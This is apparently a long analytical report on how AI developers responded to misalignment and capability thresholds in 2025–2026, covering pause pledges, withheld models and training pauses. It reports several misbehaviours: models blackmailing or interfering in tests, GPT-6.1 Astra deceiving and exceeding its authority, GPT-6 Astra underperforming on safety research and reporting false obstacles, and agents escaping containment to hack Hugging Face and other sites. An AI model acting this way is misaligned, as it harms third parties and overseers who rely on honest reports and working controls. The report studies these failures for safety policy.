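The last result is the most encouraging because the training was the least similar to the tests. The model learned to give thoughtful advice to a person tempted to break a rule, and it then behaved better in tests that gave it a reason to break one itself.

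Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, almost never blackmailed anyone in this kind of test. However, Anthropic had trained it on artificial scenarios similar to the test, and it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training may stop the tested behavior without fixing the underlying problem. It also makes the test less useful, since a low score no longer shows that the model would behave well elsewhere. The only released models Anthropic trained on these scenarios were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. For later models it changed its method, broadening the safety training instead of patching this one behavior.

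The broader training did not eliminate misbehaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes new scenarios, including one in which a fictional AI company goes ahead with an experiment despite the model's objections. Five newer Claude models each interfered without permission in 2 to 13 of 20 runs, though they always told the team. Open interference is less dangerous than blackmail, because people can see it and undo it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. The figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers searched for scenarios that produced failures, partly by trying them on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

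Anthropic therefore made a lasting change without any known delay to a launch. Competition should be least likely to prevent changes like this. The research took time, but the company could do it while selling its existing models, and the most effective data set was small. Anthropic also had little reason to fear losing customers to a better-behaved rival in the meantime. Willison reports in *Agentic Misalignment* that when Anthropic ran similar tests on 16 models, it found that the problem was not unique to its own.

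### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is the natural standard for judging later versions. OpenAI reported that it was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at doing only what it was authorised to do. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also based a test on the July incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards overstepped its limits in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI's launch announcement.

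The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reached a less favourable result than the perfect score on the developer's own test. It found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

GPT-6 Astra was also harder to monitor. Developers try to catch bad intentions by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering or acting. OpenAI found that this reasoning had become less revealing, and that the model could sometimes misbehave undetected when testers instructed it to. The company released GPT-6 Astra anyway and began monitoring all outside use in which the model operates tools, which takes significant computing power. At the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that progress in intelligence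 did not guarantee progress in alignment (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done. Mint, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor.

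The improvement and the faults may be connected. Developers make a model less lazy by training it to persist when a task gets hard, and a persistent model may do things nobody authorised. Jain said there is a trade-off in anything involving safety and alignment (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Withholding GPT-6.1 was a commercial setback for OpenAI. It announced the decision on the eve of its developer conference, where it has often presented new products, and while it was trying to win business customers from Anthropic. But the setback was limited, because customers could still use GPT-6 Astra and received GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. GPT-6.1 had been planned for October, so they waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new model. Investors also remained interested. Bloomberg (2026) reported that OpenAI was raising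 money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

The timing makes it harder to know why OpenAI acted. The Hugging Face attack had drawn attention to agents that exceed their authority, and days before the announcement OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after another incident. Releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been embarrassing and perhaps legally risky. OpenAI's safety team may still have had decisive evidence, but we can't tell from this decision what the company would do about a similar fault when fewer people were watching.

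### What seven weeks changed

Mowshowitz quotes the highlights of GPT-6.2 Astra's system card. They compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra as follows:

| What OpenAI tested | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Most aspects of alignment, especially when working as an agent | Similar |
| Reporting obstacles that it knew about | Worse: it left them out more often |
| Awareness of being tested | More signs of it |
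| Monitorability of its reasoning | Lower in some tests |
| Resistance to users who try to talk it out of its safety rules | Worse, so OpenAI adjusted when the model refuses high-risk requests |

None of these alignment results is an improvement. The closest is OpenAI's statement in its launch announcement that the model follows directions more closely when it produces slides, documents and spreadsheets. That helps customers, but it is little evidence of whether the model stays within its authority.

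GPT-6.2 Astra is nevertheless probably better aligned than GPT-6.1 Astra, the version OpenAI withheld. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matches GPT-6 Astra in most tests. The press reports describe GPT-6.1 Astra's faults but give no scores, so outsiders can't measure the difference. The repair also seems incomplete. OpenAI had objected to how GPT-6.1 Astra reported its work, and GPT-6.2 Astra omits obstacles from its reports more often than the model already on sale does. Omitting an obstacle is not as bad as claiming to have done work that never happened, but either could lead a user to trust unfinished or incorrect work.

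The similar scores are less reassuring because the model shows more awareness of being tested. If two models each misbehave in 5% of tests, but the second behaves well partly because it more often suspects a test, the second will probably misbehave more in real use. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The highlights are consistent with his conclusion but don't prove it, because recognising a test does not always change what a model does.

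Matching GPT-6 Astra is also a lower standard than it seemed when that model came out. OpenAI later reported that the model did worse on coding tasks presented as safety research. It met about 10% of the hidden criteria on those tasks, compared with about 16% on equivalent tasks presented as capabilities work, according to Mowshowitz in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The model sometimes reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag this as misalignment. Marcus Williams, quoted in the same article, sees no evidence of a deliberate strategy and suggests that the model found the tasks suspicious but didn't want to refuse openly. Even so, the effect could slow the research developers need to correct such faults.

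OpenAI made clearer progress on its safeguards, which it called its strongest yet. It expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, strengthened the containment of models during internal training and testing, and restricted access to versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuse fewer requests. The main result of the seven weeks therefore seems to be a release with better safeguards. This is useful because a good safeguard can stop an action whatever the model intended. But monitoring depends partly on reading the model's reasoning, which has become less reliable. Mowshowitz accepts that monitors with access to both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, at least for now.

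The three decisions are consistent with a rule of releasing a model if it is at least roughly as well aligned as its predecessor. OpenAI held back the version that overstepped its authority and misreported its work, and released the two that it considered to meet that standard, even though both were harder to monitor. OpenAI has not stated such a rule, and three decisions are too few to establish one. If it does decide this way, each release becomes the standard for the next, so a gradual decline in monitorability might never stop a launch. NASA similarly treated each successful flight as a precedent for accepting more damage to the O-rings. OpenAI is in a better position than NASA was, because it publishes the decline and spends money on compensating for it. But it is also releasing more powerful models, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the first that it has released after rating it High for the ability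 to improve AI systems, so the same rate of misbehaviour could do more damage.

### Other reasons to restrict a launch

Developers have also restricted launches because of what a model can do, whether or not it misbehaves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all limit their most powerful hacking tools to approved customers, according to Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. In June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). These restrictions show that developers sometimes accept fewer customers at first, but they are weak evidence that finding misalignment changes launches. Checking who customers are can keep a hacking tool away from criminals, but it doesn't help if the model oversteps its instructions.

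The developers of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6.1 Astra disclosed the misalignment they found, so the two models are not a representative sample. If another developer reports no misalignment, that is not evidence that its models behave better.

### Models that staff think nobody should release

A week after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, more than two dozen sources told Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' unreleased models were safe to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models showed little of their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Staff disagreed about whether researchers could solve the problem. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training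 new ones. Some also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to allow time for better security. Neither spokesperson addressed how the models had behaved in tests.

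Axios published no test data, so outsiders can't check whether the models are as hard to control as its sources say. Interviews with two dozen people also can't show how widespread the concern is, partly because worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a journalist. But the companies had already reported that models they did release were becoming harder to monitor, which makes the account more plausible.

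Keeping these models for internal use would protect customers, but not the rest of the world. Axios notes that unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A company that withheld a model would lose sales but could still use it for research, including research on more capable models, so withholding it might reduce the company's lead less than it appears to. Withholding the most capable models would also end iterative deployment for them, because outside users would no longer find faults that the developer had missed.

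## Capability thresholds and the rewriting of pause pledges

Capability thresholds apply no matter how well a model behaves. Developers are meant to decide how they will respond when a model reaches a threshold before they have a finished model to sell, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both since changed the conditions under which they would hold a model back.

### What developers did when they first reached a threshold

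The table lists the main first crossings of capability thresholds from May 2025 to November 2026. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards meant to stop people from stealing a model or using it to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

| First crossing | Measured or assumed | Main safeguards added | Known delay | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3: Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Assumed, because Anthropic could not rule it out | Filters that block help with such weapons, tighter security around the model's parameters | None | Yes |
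| OpenAI's High level in biology: ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Assumed | Training to refuse, monitoring, bans for misuse | None | Yes |
| Google's early-warning levels for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons: two Gemini 2.5 models, 2025 | Tests reached the warning level, which Google sets below the threshold itself | Extra precautions against misuse | None | Yes |
| OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity: GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Assumed | Monitoring, special access for security professionals | None | Yes |
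| OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity: GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Assumed possible in August, then measured | Stricter isolation, wider monitoring, more refusals | Several weeks for parts of its development and release | Yes, with restricted hacking abilities |
| OpenAI's High level in AI self-improvement: GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Measured | Wider monitoring, stronger containment | None linked to the threshold | Yes |

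Every model in the table reached customers. In three cases, the developer added safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Thiokol's engineers faced the opposite standard on the night before Challenger's launch, when they were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

The precaution caused little or no delay because the developers had worked on these safeguards in advance. This makes the early cases hard to interpret, since a company would also see no delay if the threshold never constrained it.

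Anthropic also made its first threshold easier to meet. About a week before it launched Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect the model from theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees working for a foreign government. Few companies could stop such insiders, so the old standard may have been unrealistic. Even so, a standard that a company can relax a week before a launch doesn't constrain the launch much.

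The most recent threshold crossing was unlikely to stop a launch. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a model as High in self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The only specific requirement it lists for that level is tighter security. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on tasks such as working out why its own past experiments had failed and shortening the training of a small language model. Mowshowitz thinks these tests give a limited picture by themselves but are good enough when combined with what staff learn from using the model. OpenAI sold the model to software developers for 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, according to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

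The Critical level in self-improvement would be harder to reconcile with a launch, because OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches this level by fully automating AI research, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

### How OpenAI rated and released GPT-6 Astra

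OpenAI's framework makes the same demand at the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model can reach that level in either of two ways:

- It finds and exploits previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
- It plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI worries that one person with such a model could attack military or industrial systems. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

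GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. But those flaws may have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a second test, built from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra's knowledge ends in April, so it is unlikely to have memorised them. It succeeded much more often than Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

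These published examples cover only a few kinds of software, whereas the definition requires "many" critical systems. OpenAI's framework allows for this gap because it bases the rating on an overall judgement of the evidence. If the rating was wrong, the company was probably too cautious, since a lower rating would have required fewer safeguards.

The delay began before the rating was final. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. It then paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Those requirements included isolated testing environments, limited network access and encrypted model parameters.

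Astra could cause harm inside OpenAI as well as through criminal use. During a test, an experimental version gained administrator control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, and staff did not notice immediately, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. Restricting customer access does not prevent this, so OpenAI also restricted internal use at first, before making Astra more widely available to its staff as a coding agent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

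On 18 August many of the affected projects were still waiting, although some training and testing of Astra continued in environments that met the new standard. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes substantial engineering work and significant costs and delays to research. Monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the work it covered. OpenAI expected staff to stop an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said teams could not proceed until they met the requirements, however long it took.

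OpenAI also held back its largest reinforcement learning run, intended for future versions of Astra, until 28 August. It had already paused some training for two weeks after the July attack on Hugging Face, so the threshold was not the only reason for the delays that summer.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The rollout began two days later, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI had not announced an original launch date, so outsiders can't tell how much the warning delayed the release.

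OpenAI offered Astra first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users. The public version would review code for weaknesses but refuse more advanced requests, such as writing a working attack as a demonstration. At first, only a small group of approved testers could use Astra's full hacking abilities, and OpenAI planned to extend access to more people who defend computer systems. In tests that used tricks to obtain forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Separate filters and monitoring had to catch the requests Astra did not refuse. According to Altman, the White House reviewed the model voluntarily and requested no changes to these safeguards.

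It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. In April 2025 it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. But in August 2026 it was still rewriting it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and Astra was weeks from release. OpenAI halted only the work that fell short of the new security requirements. This may satisfy the rule, which lets development resume once the company has specified safeguards. But OpenAI already had a model that might have reached Critical while it was still deciding what that level should require, so it set the standard under pressure from the launch. Under the framework, the internal group that judges safeguards is also supposed to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours patches.

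### Why Anthropic held back Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not release the model to the public. The danger was again hacking. Mowshowitz explained in *Claude Mythos* that public access would give attackers previously unknown ways into every major operating system and browser. Anthropic instead gave access to about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, through its Project Glasswing programme. The partners could use the model to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model.

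In October Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had had models of this class since February. It made them generally available in June, once stronger safeguards against hacking were ready. He wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

Anthropic probably gave up less than the full four months, because it would have needed some of that time to test any new model and prepare its launch. If this normally took six weeks, for example, the extra delay was about two and a half months.

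Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve the model to everyone. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argues that this probably influenced the decision, and notes that Claude's website had been available only 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days (about 27 hours of downtime). Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* raises the same possibility and asks whether "most dangerous" has become a way of saying "most powerful".

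The model's abilities were probably real. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had shown many bugs the model had found, and that some of the world's largest technology and security companies cooperated with the programme. If the claims had been false, those companies would have found out quickly. It was harder to judge how much better Mythos was than existing tools. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, noted that Anthropic had not compared the model with traditional programs for finding flaws or reported how often it raised false alarms. Even if the danger was real, a shortage of computers could have been a second motive.

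According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, despite the restrictions on access. The programme still gave defenders a head start, which they used. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws, so the partners had about six months before a close equivalent appeared elsewhere.

Anthropic seems to have acted on its own judgement here rather than on a written rule. Its earlier policies listed hacking as an ability to investigate but set no formal threshold that would trigger particular safeguards. It also had a lead of several months that it could use to take precautions, like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

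### How Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause

Anthropic changed the conditions under which it would pause in the same month that it first had a model of this class. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements. The policy allowed looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a catastrophe. A version from October 2024 went further and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was passing the same threshold without equivalent protections and this posed a serious risk to the world.

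Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, weakened the main promise. Anthropic would still delay development and release when necessary, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

The old condition depended on whether Anthropic's safeguards were ready, while the new one also depends on how close its rivals are, which Anthropic judges itself. The quoted condition doesn't specify how many months count as a significant lead, and leads can disappear quickly. In late September 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that he thought Anthropic had a clear edge among the most capable models. About two months later, he reported that an index combining many tests placed Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models almost level.

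Anthropic defended the change by arguing, in effect, that someone else would build the technology if Anthropic didn't. It also said that tests often can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements without help from governments. The new policy loosened one obligation but added others, including regular reports on risk and a public plan for improving safety.

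An episode around the same time offers some support for its reasoning. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, rival OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the military's classified networks, though it said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. But Anthropic also benefited, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days. Quietly delaying a model might not earn the same reward, because it is much less visible to customers than refusing a contract.

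Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against risks from advanced AI, told Axios that the companies had created this problem themselves. He said they should have pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law, so that no company had to keep them alone. He thought Anthropic's change was the most striking because the company had talked the most about safety. His criticism about regulation is less fair to Anthropic, which endorsed a California law on frontier AI in 2025. But one state's law doesn't bind foreign rivals or require every developer to pause together.

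The Mythos delay shows that Anthropic can still wait a long time under the weaker promise. But Anthropic had a lead of several months, and the revision matters most when it has no lead. Race pressure is strongest then, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a developer with no lead takes no precautions at all. The 2023 promise covered that situation, while the 2026 version allows Anthropic to carry on.

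### How a careless rival can lower the standard

OpenAI had added a clause about its rivals ten months earlier, in April 2025. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can adjust its own requirements for that kind of ability. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and then meet three conditions:

- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
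- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards still protect people better than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is similar to that of Glover's weapons scientist. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, blocking the same help in OpenAI's model prevents less harm. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 20%, the third condition would let OpenAI drop to 21%. Only the first condition could prevent that, and it depends on OpenAI's own estimate of how much harm the change would do.

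That estimate could easily be too low. A second unsafe model gives criminals an alternative if the first model's developer improves its safeguards or blocks them. Several developers could also each conclude that their own contribution was small, like Glover's bandits with their single beans. The clause does at least prevent a silent change, and OpenAI did not rely on it for Astra, justifying that release by concluding that its safeguards were sufficient.

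Even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause, the group that judges whether its safeguards are sufficient must consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. But OpenAI defines its High level in biology by comparison with the tools available in 2021, so a model that meets that level is still rated High even if rivals have since released something equally dangerous.

The 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the dangers that OpenAI tracks with thresholds. OpenAI argued that persuasion needed society-wide solutions and did not fit its definition of severe harm, and said it would rely on usage rules and investigations instead. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the revision followed reports that OpenAI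 had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, then responsible for preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike a good balance.

Google moved in the opposite direction on persuasion in September 2025, when it added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale in high-stakes situations. It also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. But Google had warned in the version it published that February that one company's security measures achieve much less if others don't adopt them, so it too had reason to watch its rivals before accepting a burdensome requirement.

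Meta's framework, from February 2025, had the bluntest stopping rules on paper. Meta would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic attack, and would stop developing one that "uniquely" made such an attack possible if it could not reduce the risk. Read literally, "uniquely" means that the rule to stop development no longer applies once a rival's model can do the same thing. A developer slightly behind the leaders might then never have to stop, even without a clause that mentions competitors.

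California and the EU now regulate some of what AI developers' safety frameworks cover. In 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with those requirements. It keeps a separate document, the *Preparedness Framework*, for practices that go beyond the law. The company can rewrite those practices more easily because they are not legally required.

### Whether a threshold has ever stopped a release

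Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic alone decides when its delays end. The same complaint applies to the whole table. If every threshold crossing ends in a release, critics can reasonably argue that the thresholds are lists of preparations rather than rules for when to stop.

Companies can fairly reply that most thresholds require safeguards and don't ban models outright. A company that holds a model back until its safeguards are ready is obeying a real rule, even if it eventually releases every model, just as an airline is when it grounds a plane until mechanics fit a missing part. The test is whether the company would have kept waiting if the safeguards had not worked.

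The delays are partial evidence against the critics' view. OpenAI stopped work on Astra before it was sure that the model was dangerous, and accepted higher computing costs and slower research. Anthropic kept the Mythos models from most customers for four months. So dangerous abilities have changed schedules, and at least one threshold contributed to those changes. But both companies had safeguards they considered adequate within months, and neither faced the harder choice of waiting indefinitely.

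OpenAI decided against releasing one finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its misalignment, not because it had reached a new capability threshold. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Any company might withhold a bad product for that reason, but it wouldn't apply to a model that customers loved even though criminals could misuse it.

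The table would also omit a dangerous model that a company had shelved without announcing it. However, the rules give companies plenty of room to justify a launch. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, without saying how small the remaining risk must be, and its leaders can reject the recommendation of its internal safety group. Unlike an AI developer, a nuclear operator can't rewrite the shutdown conditions in its licence on its own.

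Under a stricter threshold, a developer would set a pass mark in advance, such as a maximum share of forbidden requests that can get past all of a model's safeguards combined, and let someone outside the company measure whether the model meets it. A developer that missed the mark would have to wait or publicly break its own rule.

Anthropic may already be facing a harder test. In November 2026 it was holding back some newer models from general release until its filters against misuse improved, according to Tech Trenches. If those filters prove hard to build and a rival releases a similar model, the company will have to choose between waiting a long time and using the exception it wrote into its policy in February.

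## The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's two training pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other AI developers. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. OpenAI had not released the main model involved, so its pre-launch checks had not yet applied.

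OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack. In September another agent escaped, and the company paused much more of its training. Because a similar fault returned so soon, outsiders can judge which of OpenAI's responses went far enough.

### An attack that the victim noticed first

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack and had reduced their usual safeguards because it expected them to stay inside a sealed test environment. Instead, the models exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and got into other companies' systems. OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol.

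METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

METR also disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motive. In July OpenAI had said that the agents were trying to obtain the answers to their hacking test, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. The remedy depends on the motive. A developer can protect answers by storing them elsewhere, but agents that study the scoring may have learned in training that pleasing the scorer earns more reward than doing the task. They could take that habit into any other test.

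Related activity began in May, according to Fortune (2026). The main attack started on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day. It reached this conclusion 12 days after the main attack began. Also on 20 July, OpenAI published its account of how well it had handled the misbehaviour of its long-running model.

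OpenAI already had the means to notice the attack sooner. It later tested the safeguards it was using at the time for customers' models and believes they would have prevented the attack. Internal monitoring concentrated on employees' use of frontier models and on the largest training runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that this monitoring did not cover every case in which a model used tools. Extending the monitoring would have taken computing power but no new discovery.

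Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, in much the same way as in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, and employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said that it had considered the episode similar to misbehaviour it had already made public, and that its disclosure practices needed to expand.

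OpenAI took even longer to discover another case. On 18 June an agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines got into an Australian medical services portal without permission. OpenAI found out on 11 August, 54 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The authorities said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data. By 23 October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

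These cases make OpenAI's prompt admission in July less impressive. It disclosed its role within a day, but the victim had already announced the attack, and OpenAI was much slower to disclose incidents that nobody outside the company had noticed.

### The first pause

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then examined each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

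OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, while staff used smaller runs to test the new safeguards. If the delay began when OpenAI traced the attack, it lasted more than five weeks. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

OpenAI used the time to better isolate its test environments. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and check its actions. In the most serious cases, the system alerts staff directly.

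If a set of tests needs 100 computers, monitoring the tests needs roughly another 20. This 20% overhead applies only to running monitored models and varies by type of work, so it does not mean that OpenAI spends a fifth of all its computing power on safety.

Experts estimated that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune (2026). That is very little for a company that investors value at more than a trillion dollars. The lost research time probably cost more, but OpenAI's post gives no amount beyond "great cost and delays". Work on products for customers continued, so the pause did not immediately reduce the company's sales.

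OpenAI was also preparing for Astra's Critical rating, but Amelia Glaese told reporters in August that everything the company was doing was meant to prevent another Hugging Face attack.

### The September escape

On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to practise finding obscure information without internet access got around its network restrictions and asked a public chatbot for help. The Reuters report carried by KSL gives the date as 2 September, probably in error. Several accounts of OpenAI's incident report give 20 September, and *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), written on 26 September, says it happened the previous weekend.

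The escape showed that OpenAI's new precautions had failed, although asking a chatbot for help is much less harmful than breaking into a company. OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

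The monitoring did catch this attempt, raising an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Mediafax. But the automatic stop did not work, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported. Staff took about two and a half hours to end the run by hand. If the alert had top priority, that was about two hours over OpenAI's 30-minute limit.

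OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by a similar route, not all of which its monitoring had rated as serious. If an agent failed to get the information it was seeking, the failure was sometimes taken as a sign that it had not got out. As with NASA's damaged O-rings, the failure of a barrier was obscured because the outcome was harmless.

OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It had announced the wider pause by 25 September and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, so this pause lasted about a week. It was shorter than the first pause but covered more of the company's work. OpenAI also decided to start a new run rather than return the escaped model to training, which meant discarding some of the computation it had already done.

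The company announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. This delay matters if developers are waiting for each other to slow down, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a rival that wanted to match OpenAI's pause would not have known it was over.

### Why the first repairs were not enough

After July, OpenAI closed some of the connections through which models might reach the internet but kept others for logging, measurement and checking users' identities. Business Standard reported that OpenAI later had its own agents look for weaknesses in these services, and they found some in almost every one. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. OpenAI told Brotli's developers, who released corrected versions.

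OpenAI had also tested its defences during the summer pause, but the September escape and the later findings suggest that those tests were not thorough enough. A larger search in August might have prevented the second pause. It might also have kept the largest training run on hold for longer, though there is no direct evidence that OpenAI cut the work short to avoid that delay.

The table classifies its main responses to the two incidents.

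| When | What OpenAI did | Type of response |
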